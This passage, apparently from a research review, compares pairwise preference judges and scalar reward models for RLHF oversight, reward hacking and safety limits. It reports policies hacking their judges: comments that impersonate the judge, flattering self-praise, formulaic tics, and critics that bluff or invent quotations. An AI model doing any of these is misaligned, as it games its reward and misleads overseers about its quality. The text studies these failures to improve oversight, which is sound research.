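### The accuracy of implicit rewards

An overseer with access to both policies can skip the inference and calculate the log-ratio directly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reported discouraging results from an early test of the log-ratio's accuracy. The study compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models trained on the same preferences, using language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters.

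On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average on those datasets, and up to 7% lower. The difference also affected further training. After two more rounds of training on examples selected using the reward, a model guided by the explicit reward won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, while one guided by the implicit reward won 11.1%.

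These results come from small models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. They still matter for preference games because a score recovered from a Nash policy is also a log-ratio and may likewise become less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. An overseer who has the preference model can query it directly and use the recovered score only as a check.

### What an audit of a pairwise model would measure

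The audits of explicit rewards described here all examine models that score one response at a time. The claim that preference games are harder to oversee depends largely on how well a similar audit would work on a pairwise preference model.

An auditor could start with the one-word test. Comparing every pair of tokens in a 128,000-token Llama vocabulary would take about 8.2 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with one fixed answer, in both orders, takes 256,000, only twice as many runs as auditing a reward model. The auditor should repeat this with several fixed answers, such as a good one, a bad one and a refusal. If the rankings largely agree, a single score would describe the model well. Otherwise, any single score would leave out part of what the model has learned.

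Running the comparison in both orders also measures how often the verdict changes when the responses switch places. This rate, and whether it is higher on dangerous prompts, matters more than the average order effect. Such inconsistencies can break the antisymmetry that the equilibrium guarantees require.

Finding cycles requires comparing every pair of responses, but on a much smaller sample. For 100 responses, that means 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 runs if each pair is judged in both orders, and 161,700 triples to check. Some cycles will be noise, since a judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. It would therefore make sense to count only cycles in which every win is clear, say above 60%, and then ask people about the same triples. If people's choices also form a cycle, the pairwise model has captured something that a reward model can't represent.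 If they don't, the cycle is an error that could distort the equilibrium.

The most informative version would copy the controlled design of the pretraining study. Researchers would train a reward model and a pairwise model from the same language model on the same preferences, plant a known bias in the data, and give each model to a separate team of auditors. Comparing how long the teams took to find the bias would directly measure how much oversight is lost without a scalar reward.

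## Whether a pairwise judge is exploited faster than a reward model

An audit can find a judge's flaws before training, but training a policy against the judge is a much more intensive search for them. Munos and colleagues' conjecture that training on preferences could avoid reward hacking therefore has to be tested during training. A fair test would train one policy on a judge's scores for single responses and another on the same judge's comparisons, then check both against correct answers that neither policy had seen.

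### Two solutions and a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this test in a side experiment. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure hacking. This setup imitates a future in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one.

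In the baseline, the judge reads one solution and votes several times on whether the final answer is right. The reward is the share of votes that say it is. In the pairwise version, the judge reads two solutions to the same problem and picks the better one. That solution gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. These are the payoffs of a preference game in which the policy plays itself. The hope was that a wrong solution would be less convincing next to a correct one.

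The policy learned to hack the pairwise judge faster than it learned to hack the baseline judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that comparison trains a policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently, but that those preferences depended on more than correctness.

The researchers call their experiment preliminary. It had no separate validation problems, and they did not study the hacked solutions in detail. Mathematics may also favour the baseline, because there is a fixed standard for whether an answer is correct, unlike for whether an essay is good.

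A pairwise judge may be exploited faster because it has to pick a winner even when both solutions are correct. Training then reinforces whatever tipped the choice, such as a confident tone. A judge that reads the solutions separately can approve both, and the equal rewards favor neither. If a policy solved 70% of problems and its two attempts were independent, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so 58% of comparisons would contain no difference in correctness. The true share is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

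Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, show that pairwise judges rarely declare a tie. They took responses that followed a set of formatting instructions and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without breaking any instruction. Four open models then judged only whether the responses followed the instructions. When the models scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the original and the rewrite tied 85% to 93% of the time. But when the models compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

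A second test used ordinary conversations. The researchers took the response a judge had rejected and rewrote it in one of the three styles. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only 9% of cases when the judge scored each response separately.

The study involved no training, so it shows how easily style sways a judge but not how fast a policy would learn to exploit this. A stable judge also isn't necessarily useful. If a judge gave every response a 6, it would never reverse a preference, but a policy couldn't learn anything from its scores.

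### A critic instead of a competitor

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues used a different game, called debate. A generator writes a solution, a critic writes a short argument against it, and the judge reads both before voting on the solution. If the generator receives a share r of the votes, the critic receives 1 − r. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

Debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on validation problems, compared with 72.6% for the single-solution baseline. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers.

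The larger difference appeared later in training. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less often. The policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

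Part of the delay may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. The published comparison also pools three baseline runs with four debate runs that had different word limits or prompts. But preliminary debates with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests the critic has to learn alongside the generator.

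Both debate and pairwise comparison are constant-sum games, but only debate reduced hacking. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a second solution that is also trying to win its approval and may use the same tricks. If both solutions impersonate the judge, comparing them gives the judge no reason to object. In debate, the judge instead sees a critique of the solution, and the critic gets a higher reward when it gives the judge a convincing reason to reject that solution.

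Debate also keeps the scalar reward, since the generator trains on the share of votes for a single solution. Its success is therefore evidence for giving the judge better information, but not for removing the scalar reward.

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge preferred long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic also learned to find fault with correct solutions, even when prompted to confirm them, because only objections earned it a reward. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They also cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate raised accuracy while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

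An extra round of argument helped when the judge was weaker. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations and bluff, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator write a rebuttal kept the judge accurate for longer than a critique alone, and a critique alone did better than no debate.

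### The advantage of pooling comparisons

The judges in these experiments were ready-made language models. A pairwise judge trained on human comparisons may have another weakness, because it may need more data than a reward model to reach the same accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a toy calculation.

A prompt has K possible responses, and the developers collect n human judgements on every pair. The true preferences come from a reward, through a simpler formula than Bradley–Terry:

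P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/2 + rᵢ − rⱼ

The rewards add up to zero, and each lies between −1/4 and 1/4. An unrestricted pairwise estimator treats each pair separately and uses the share of judgements that favoured yᵢ. A reward estimator pools all the comparisons that involve a response:

estimate of rᵢ = (1/K) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ (share favouring yᵢ over yⱼ − 1/2)

It then predicts each preference from the difference between two estimated rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is no more than:

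- √( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ) for the pairwise estimator, where M = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs
- √( 2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ) for the reward estimator

With 100 responses, 100 judgements per pair and 95% confidence, the bound is about 25 percentage points for the pairwise estimator and 4 for the reward estimator. The pairwise estimator would need about 37 times as many judgements to match the reward estimator's bound. The ratio of the two bounds is about six regardless of the number of judgements per pair, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses.

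These are upper bounds, so a larger one doesn't prove that the actual error is larger. But in this toy case, the standard errors differ by a similar factor. When people are close to evenly split, the standard error for a single pair is 5 percentage points with the pairwise estimator and about 0.7 points with the reward estimator.

The toy case favours the reward estimator because it assumes that a true reward exists. In the three-group cycle of Munos and colleagues, the fitted rewards are nearly equal, so the reward estimator would predict close to 50% for every pair and be wrong by about 17 percentage points on each, however much data it had. The pairwise estimator's error bound falls below that level at about 87 judgements per pair and keeps falling with more data.

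In the example, the pairwise estimator also cannot learn anything about one pair from another. Neural networks share parameters across pairs, so they pool information to some extent. For example, the preference models that Formenti and colleagues trained convert each response into a list of 16 numbers and compute every comparison from two such lists.

How much a policy can exploit the remaining errors depends on its opponent. Against an opponent that gives all K responses equally often, a response's estimated win rate is an average over all its comparisons. That average equals the estimated reward plus one half, so it is exactly as accurate as the reward estimate. Against an opponent that almost always gives the same response, the win rate depends on the estimate for a single pair. The extra error therefore matters most once the policies in the game have settled on a few responses.

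A scalar reward model can get some of the benefits of comparison by training on differences between ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways to fit a scalar reward to numerical ratings. One predicts each rating, and the other predicts the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt. If raters mark down every answer to a medical question by two points, the penalty cancels in the differences, but a model that predicts the ratings themselves has to account for it.

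When the developer chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions, such shared penalties add a term to the error bound for ratings but not to the bound for differences. When rewards are linear in a set of features, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the shared bias but can make the estimates noisier, depending on how the features vary between responses to the same prompt.

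### Disagreement as a warning sign

Developers would like to find any errors in a learned judge before a policy exploits them. Formenti and colleagues tested whether disagreement within an ensemble helps identify these errors. They trained five preference models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model, each on its own set of about 10,000 comparisons. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the labels in place of people.

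On 37,614 new comparisons, the ensemble's average prediction contradicted DeepSeek's label 24.3% of the time. It did so 8% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the five predictions varied least, and 40.6% of the time in the tenth where they varied most.

Disagreement is thus useful for deciding which predictions to send to human labellers, but the tenth with the most disagreement contains only about a sixth of all the errors. A randomly chosen error has higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

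A simpler measure, how close the ensemble's average prediction was to 50%, did somewhat better at identifying errors. When a wrong prediction was compared with a correct one, the wrong one was closer to 50% in 71% of cases. Among the tenth of comparisons with predictions closest to 50%, the error rate was 47.5%. Some of these may be near-ties, where a single label from DeepSeek means little.

Neither measure can detect an error that all five models make confidently. This limit is serious during training because a policy that learns to avoid disputed comparisons could still exploit errors the models share.

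The researchers also trained two policies to search for disputed comparisons. The first learns to write responses that are hard to dispute, and the second writes an alternative to each response that makes the five models disagree as much as possible. After training, 9.6% of the policies' comparisons were both highly disputed and wrong, compared with 4.4% for the untrained policies.

The trained policies produced fewer errors overall, 19.4% compared with 34.3%, so the gain was in errors the ensemble could flag. Formenti and colleagues have not yet shown that correcting these errors makes a judge harder to exploit.

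### Win rates as bounded rewards

The best evidence in favour of pairwise comparison comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt. When they used scores from the model UnifiedReward as the reward, the scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. With another scoring model, HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps.

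They then kept UnifiedReward and changed only how training used its scores. They compared the scores of every pair of images in a group and set each image's reward to the share of its comparisons that it won. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. Because the scoring model was the same, the improvement must have come from the change to relative rewards.

The table shows results on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts and on two quality measures that were not used in training.

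| Training reward | Match to prompt | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 61.30 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Converting the scores to win rates improved these measures only slightly, so the evidence that the conversion reduced hacking comes mainly from how the images look. The pairwise judge improved the measures more, but it was a different model, so its advantage may come from better judgement as well as from direct comparison.

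Wang and colleagues attribute the original problem to an "illusory advantage". GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four images score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04, their adjusted rewards are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same result, so training treats tiny differences like large ones.

Win rates don't solve this problem. The same four images win none, a third, two thirds and all of their comparisons, and GRPO adjusts these win rates to the same values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

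A more convincing explanation is that win rates limit the effect of outliers. Suppose one image in a group of eight exploits a flaw in the scoring model and scores far above the rest. Its adjusted reward can approach 2.65 with raw scores, but can't exceed 1.53 with win rates if there are no ties. The exploit still wins every comparison, so training encourages it, but less strongly.

This could also explain why comparison helped here but made matters worse in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues' baseline reward was a share of votes, so it already lay between 0 and 1. Comparison had no extreme scores to limit there, but it still forced the judge to choose between equally correct solutions. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

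If it is right, developers can get the benefit without a preference game by keeping a scalar reward model and converting its scores to win rates within each group. Wang and colleagues recommend this conversion to anyone who has only scalar rewards.

Their test of noisy preferences is weaker evidence about hacking. Reversing a random 10% of the pairwise verdicts lowered the score for matching prompts only from 69.46 to 67.92, but random errors don't favour any particular style, so a policy can't learn to exploit them as it can a consistent bias.

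Evidence from text is harder to interpret. In Jia and colleagues' writing experiment, the model trained with a pairwise judge improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better than the one trained with a scalar reward. But the pairwise judge also wrote out principles and a critique before scoring the two responses, while the scalar reward model gave only a number. Either difference could explain the result. *UniCreative* (2026), a later project on creative writing, cites this work and asserts that comparison reduces hacks such as padding answers. Its judge also combines comparison with written reasoning, so it does not separate their effects either.

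### Checking one kind of judge with another

Comparison can also hide reward hacking if developers use it to evaluate the finished model. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge that scored responses against written criteria. One version gave a bonus to any response that praised itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus instead of quality. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the planted bias in six of eight settings.

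A model that learned self-praise while training on instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses in pairs, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the hacks happened to match the pairwise judge's preferences.

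The pattern did not hold for a model that learned self-praise while training on medical questions, whose scores fell on both its medical benchmark and Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard scores were all low, between 7.0 and 10.7, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Arena-Hard also covers different tasks, and a model can get worse at one task without getting worse at others. Even so, a steady pairwise win rate is weak evidence that a policy hasn't hacked its reward.

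Some developers train with one kind of model and evaluate with both. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes this practice for Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team uses a reward model that scores single responses for reinforcement learning. Before release, it uses both that model and a pairwise model to calculate the new version's win rate against the previous one, partly to reduce the effect of reward hacking.

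In one release, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, well above the usual range of 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. In a live trial, the new version barely changed how many people engaged with the characters and reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of conversations, as a sign that the policy has overfitted to the reward model.

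The warning in this case came from comparing two sets of conversations, so it doesn't show how much the pairwise model added. Meta built both models from Llama 3.1 70B and trained them on the same pool of preference data, so both could favor a response that exploits an error in that data.

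## Whether safety limits can be added to a preference game

Training can exploit errors in either kind of judge, so developers may want limits on unsafe behaviour that apply regardless of what the judge prefers. With a scalar reward, they can subtract a penalty from the score of an unsafe response. A preference game has no such score, and removing one response from the game can change how often the policy should give the others.

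### Fixed penalties

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from the simplest scalar method. Each response has a label s, which is 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Training replaces the helpfulness reward r with

r(x, y) − C · s(x, y)

In the closed-form optimum, the penalty C multiplies the odds of an unsafe response against any safe one by e^(−C/β). With β = 0.1 and C = 2, those odds fall by a factor of about 485 million. As C grows, the probability of every unsafe response approaches zero. The penalty doesn't change the rewards of safe responses, so the odds between any two of them stay the same.

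A very large C makes updates unstable in practice, because the training loss contains the factor e^(−C) or e^C for pairs with one unsafe response, and this factor vanishes or explodes. Nguyen and colleagues get the effect of a very large C by editing the data instead. If labellers preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the developers swap the labels, since a large penalty would outweigh any difference in helpfulness. If both responses are unsafe, the developers drop the pair. They then train on the remaining pairs with a moderate C.

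Dropping pairs means the model learns nothing from them about which unsafe answers are less bad. The idealised formula does not capture this drawback, which matters if a user still manages to get an unsafe answer out of the trained model.

Developers who lack safety labels can try to learn a safety penalty from comparisons. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied this in simulated control tasks where users had different goals but all avoided unsafe states. They prove that if every user cares enough about safety, a reward learned from unlimited comparisons ranks all safe behaviour above all unsafe behaviour. But when they added the learned reward to the reward for a new task, the results depended heavily on the weight they gave it. The learned reward also contained the goals of whichever users supplied the most data. In a running task, most comparisons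 favoured a target speed of zero, so the "safety" reward also favoured standing still.

### Limits on average cost

Developers can also set a limit and let training find the size of the penalty. The best-known method of this kind is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Wei and colleagues describe it, labellers compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Developers fit a reward model r to the first set of comparisons and a cost model c to the second, both with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then solve

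maximise average r − β · KL(π, μ), subject to average c ≤ 0

One way to keep the average cost at or below zero is to train the policy on r − λ · c, where r is the reward, c is the cost, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier rises when the average cost is above zero and falls when it is below zero, but never becomes negative. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so the method also needs labels that mark individual responses as safe or unsafe.

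Ideally, every response would have to stay below the limit, but that condition is hard to enforce with a neural network. A limit on the average is much weaker. If 99% of responses have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, so the policy meets the limit.

The numerical limit a developer sets can also be hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues tested PD-DPO, a method related to Safe RLHF that doesn't use a trained cost model. With the limit set to 1.20, the policy's responses had an average cost of −10.1, as scored by a separate cost model. The average was −3.0 with a limit of 1.28 and −0.8 with a limit of 1.40. The helpfulness score rose from 2.4 to 8.1 as the limit rose from 1.20 to 1.40. Small changes in the limit had large effects, and the researchers could tell what each limit achieved only by measuring cost separately.

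The policy and the multiplier can also oscillate. When λ is high, the policy becomes cautious and its cost falls below the limit. Then λ falls, the policy becomes less cautious and its cost rises again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a very simple game, which in one dimension has these updates:

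- x ← x + α · y
- y ← y − α · x

The solution is x = y = 0. If both updates use the old values, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows about twelvefold in 500 steps.

Standard theory for multiplier methods therefore covers only the average of the policies from a training run, but developers release the last one. Li and colleagues propose a version that predicts the next policy and multiplier before making each update, which damps the oscillation. They prove that the last policy converges when it can be any probability distribution over responses. For neural networks, they prove only that it ends up near the best solution, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and what the network can represent.

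### Penalties written during training

Fixed labels and cost models cover only the kinds of behaviour that somebody thought to label. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a method called Dynalize that adds penalties as new problems appear:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, along with their reward scores. It also sees which of them training is reinforcing.
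2. If the reward model seems to favour an undesirable habit, the language model writes a description of the habit, which becomes a new penalty. It must find the habit in responses to at least two prompts.
3. A smaller language model checks every later response against the whole list and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any longer.

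The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. They used separate benchmarks to check whether the responses were really improving.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
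| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic" regardless of the prompt. Habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the source of the writing prompts, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

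Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They retrained it on its original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that showed the penalised habits, then used it to train a new policy. That policy hacked the new reward model too, mostly through different habits. This is a good reason to watch the policy during training, whatever kind of judge the developers use.

The penalties mainly targeted formulaic writing and weak counselling, so the experiment doesn't show that Dynalize would stop dangerous answers, although the score for ethical and professional conduct did end higher with penalties (4.32) than without them (3.98). The method also can't prevent a problem from first appearing, because it uses only what the policy has already written.

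A developer whose algorithm turns pairwise verdicts into win rates could use the same list and subtract the penalties from each response's win rate. The penalties' sizes would need adjusting, since a penalty of 0.5 equals the difference between winning every comparison and winning half of them. In a preference game, each new penalty would also change the equilibrium, including the probabilities of responses that don't trigger the penalty.

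### What barring an answer does to a game

For example, suppose three answers form a cycle in which y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3, and y₃ is unsafe. Without restrictions, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time.

Suppose the developers bar both players from using y₃. Only y₁ and y₂ remain, and y₂ beats y₁ in two thirds of comparisons, so the solution is to give y₂ every time. An unrestricted rival that always gives y₃ would beat this policy two thirds of the time.

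The developers could instead bar only the policy they are training and let its opponent use all three answers. If the policy gives y₁ with probability p and y₂ otherwise, its win rates against the two most dangerous replies are:

- against y₂: p · 1/3 + (1 − p) · 1/2 = 1/2 − p/6
- against y₃: p · 2/3 + (1 − p) · 1/3 = 1/3 + p/3

The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. The policy then gives y₁ a third of the time and y₂ two thirds, and it wins at least 4/9 of comparisons against any rival.

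The developers might also leave training alone and add a filter that blocks y₃ afterwards. The table compares all of these options.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | lowest win rate against safe rivals | lowest win rate against any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no restriction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| filter added after training | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| both players barred | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 33.3% |
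| only the trained policy barred | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 44.4% | 44.4% |

The filtered policy is no longer an equilibrium of any of these games, and always giving y₂ beats it. With a scalar reward, by contrast, removing the unsafe responses from the best policy and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives exactly the policy that an infinitely large penalty would have produced, so developers can add the filter before or after training.

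When preferences are cyclic, adding a penalty to a scalar reward can misrepresent preferences among the remaining answers. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives all three answers the same reward. A penalty that rules out y₃ leaves the rewards of y₁ and y₂ unchanged, so if the reference policy is uniform, the trained policy gives each of them half the time, even though two thirds of people prefer y₂ to y₁. The developers could correct this by refitting the reward to comparisons that exclude y₃.

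Barring both players from giving y₃ seems better for most purposes. If nobody should ever give y₃, it doesn't matter that the policy loses votes to it. Barring only the trained policy makes it give y₁ a third of the time, even though most people prefer y₂ to y₁, just to do better against an answer it must never give. Barring only the policy also breaks the symmetry that makes self-play possible, so the developers would have to train a second model as the opponent, and that model would learn to give unsafe answers whenever they win.

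### How far bounded payoffs can suppress an answer

Real models can produce far too many responses for developers to bar the unsafe ones one by one. Developers need a classifier or a judge to recognise unsafe responses, and a way to make those responses lose their comparisons.

One option is to swap preference labels, as Nguyen and colleagues do, until every safe response beats every unsafe one. If the game has no KL penalty, Smith consistency then rules out every unsafe response, just as it rules out any single response that loses to all the others.

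A KL penalty limits how much training can suppress a response. At equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(win rate / τ), and a win rate can't fall below zero. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a response that loses every comparison, relative to one that wins half of them, by e⁻⁵, or about 1/148.

Suppose the judge always prefers a safe response to an unsafe one and declares a tie between two responses of the same kind. Safe responses then have a win rate exactly 50 percentage points higher than unsafe ones against any policy. If the reference policy gives an unsafe response 10% of the time, the Nash policy gives one about once in 1,300 responses. On a prompt designed to bypass the model's safeguards, the reference policy might give an unsafe response 90% of the time. The Nash policy would still give one 5.7% of the time,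 even though the judge is never wrong.

A scalar penalty has no such ceiling, because developers can make C as large as they like. In a preference game, they can lower τ. With τ = 0.05, the cut is 1/22,000 instead of 1/148, but the policy can also move further from the reference policy in every other respect. They could also use the log-odds of winning as the payoff instead of the probability. Log-odds are unbounded, but a few overconfident predictions could then dominate training.

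A more direct solution is to put a scalar penalty into the game. Let u(π) be the share of a policy's responses that a classifier marks as unsafe, and let each player pay for its own:

P(π ≻ π′) − C · u(π) + C · u(π′)

The two payoffs still sum to one, so a single policy can play both roles. At equilibrium, the penalty multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by a further factor of e^(−C/τ). With C = 1 and τ = 0.1, the probability of an unsafe response on the difficult prompt falls from 5.7% to about three in a million. In the three-answer cycle without a KL penalty, any C above 1/6 makes y₂ the winner.

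A preference game can include a strong safety penalty, but the penalty is a number assigned to a single response, so it requires judging that response in absolute terms rather than by comparing it with another. Training with such a penalty still needs a scalar signal for safety, even without a scalar reward for helpfulness.

### A limit learned from comparisons

Wei and colleagues show how far developers can get without numerical rewards or costs. Their method, PD-IPO, works with two probabilities for each response. Let a_r be the chance that people find the response more helpful than one drawn from the reference policy, and a_c the chance that they find it more harmful than one drawn from the reference policy. The aim is to

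maximise average a_r − β · KL(π, μ), subject to average a_c ≤ κ

The reference policy scores one half on both measures. Wei and colleagues use a limit of κ = 0.4 in their language-model experiments, which means that people should find the trained policy's responses more harmful than the reference policy's at most 40% of the time.

Training has two stages. The first ignores harm:

1. Estimate a_r for each response by comparing it with samples from the reference policy.
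2. Use the IPO loss to train a policy for helpfulness alone.

The second stage estimates a_c in the same way, then repeats a cycle:

1. For the current multiplier λ, train a new policy by adjusting the helpful one. If one response has a higher a_c than another, its log-odds against the other fall by λ/β times the difference.
2. Estimate the new policy's average a_c. To save sampling, reuse responses from the reference policy and weight each by how much more or less likely the new policy is to give it.
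3. Add η · (average a_c − κ) to λ, where η is a step size, and keep λ between a small positive minimum and a fixed maximum.

For example, if two responses have a_c of 80% and 30%, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the adjustment lowers the log-odds of the more harmful response by 2.5, which cuts its odds about twelvefold. Because each a_c is bounded, a fixed λ limits how much the adjustment can suppress a response, but λ can grow, which raises that limit.

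PD-IPO's limit is relative to the reference policy, which can make it too weak or too strict. If the reference policy explains how to make a poison whenever someone asks, a policy that gives slightly vaguer instructions could meet the limit. If all the reference policy's responses are harmless, comparisons of harm are close to coin flips, and a limit of 40% may be impossible to meet. The limit also applies to the average over all prompts, so a policy could be more harmful than the reference policy on every request about weapons and still meet the limit by being less harmful on more common topics.

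Like IPO, PD-IPO has a fixed opponent and isn't a full preference game. Removing a response from the policy therefore doesn't change the a_r of the other responses, so PD-IPO avoids the complications of the barred-answer example in the same way a scalar reward does.

Wei and colleagues prove bounds on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best permitted policy and how far it can exceed the limit. Both bounds shrink as the number of rounds and comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, and that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

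The bounds also depend on how much more likely the trained policy is than the reference policy to give any one response. In the worst case, with β = 0.1 and λ at the experiments' cap of 4, this ratio could reach e⁵⁰, which would make the bounds useless. The actual ratio may be much smaller. A version that collects fresh comparisons removes this dependence, but Wei and colleagues tested it only in simulations with 30 prompts and 10 responses.

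The guarantees cover an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds, so a single policy could break the limit. If half the policies have an average a_c of 30% and half have 50%, the mixture meets a limit of 40% exactly, even though half the policies exceed it. Developers who release a single policy would therefore have to test that policy against the limit before release.

The experiments used a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The table shows results for two base models, and higher is better in every column. SafeDPO is a fixed-penalty method that trains directly on pairs. Nguyen and colleagues show that it is a special case of their own method.

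| | Llama 3 8B, safety | Llama 3 8B, helpfulness | Qwen 2.5 7B, safety | Qwen 2.5 7B, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

PD-IPO had the best safety scores on both models and the best helpfulness score on Llama. On Qwen, PD-DPO with λ = 1 was more helpful but much less safe. These results are promising for a method that fits no reward or cost function, but each comes from a single training run. The experiments in the table kept λ fixed, so they don't test the safety limit. On a third base model, a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, Wei and colleagues report strong results for the version that adjusts λ. The safety and helpfulness scores come from a conventional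 cost model and reward model, so the researchers still relied on scalar scores to judge the results.

### Setting an absolute limit in a game

A limit based on safe and unsafe labels would avoid the problems of a relative one. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) combines such labels with pairwise preferences, without training a reward model or a cost model. Its method, PreSa, scores each piece of recorded behaviour by how much training has raised or lowered its probability. It then uses a multiplier to enforce the requirement that these scores separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones reliably enough.

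On simulated robot and driving tasks, PreSa was at least as safe as methods with access to the true costs. But its limit applies to how well the policy's probabilities classify recorded examples, not to how often the policy behaves unsafely. The method also isn't a game, and Gong and colleagues did not test it on language models.

A preference game with an absolute safety limit has a well-defined solution. Suppose both players may use only policies whose share of unsafe responses, u(π), is at most κ. Because u is an average over responses, a blend of two permitted policies is also permitted, so the minimax theorem applies. As long as some policy meets the limit, there is a constrained Nash policy that wins at least half the time against every rival that also meets it.

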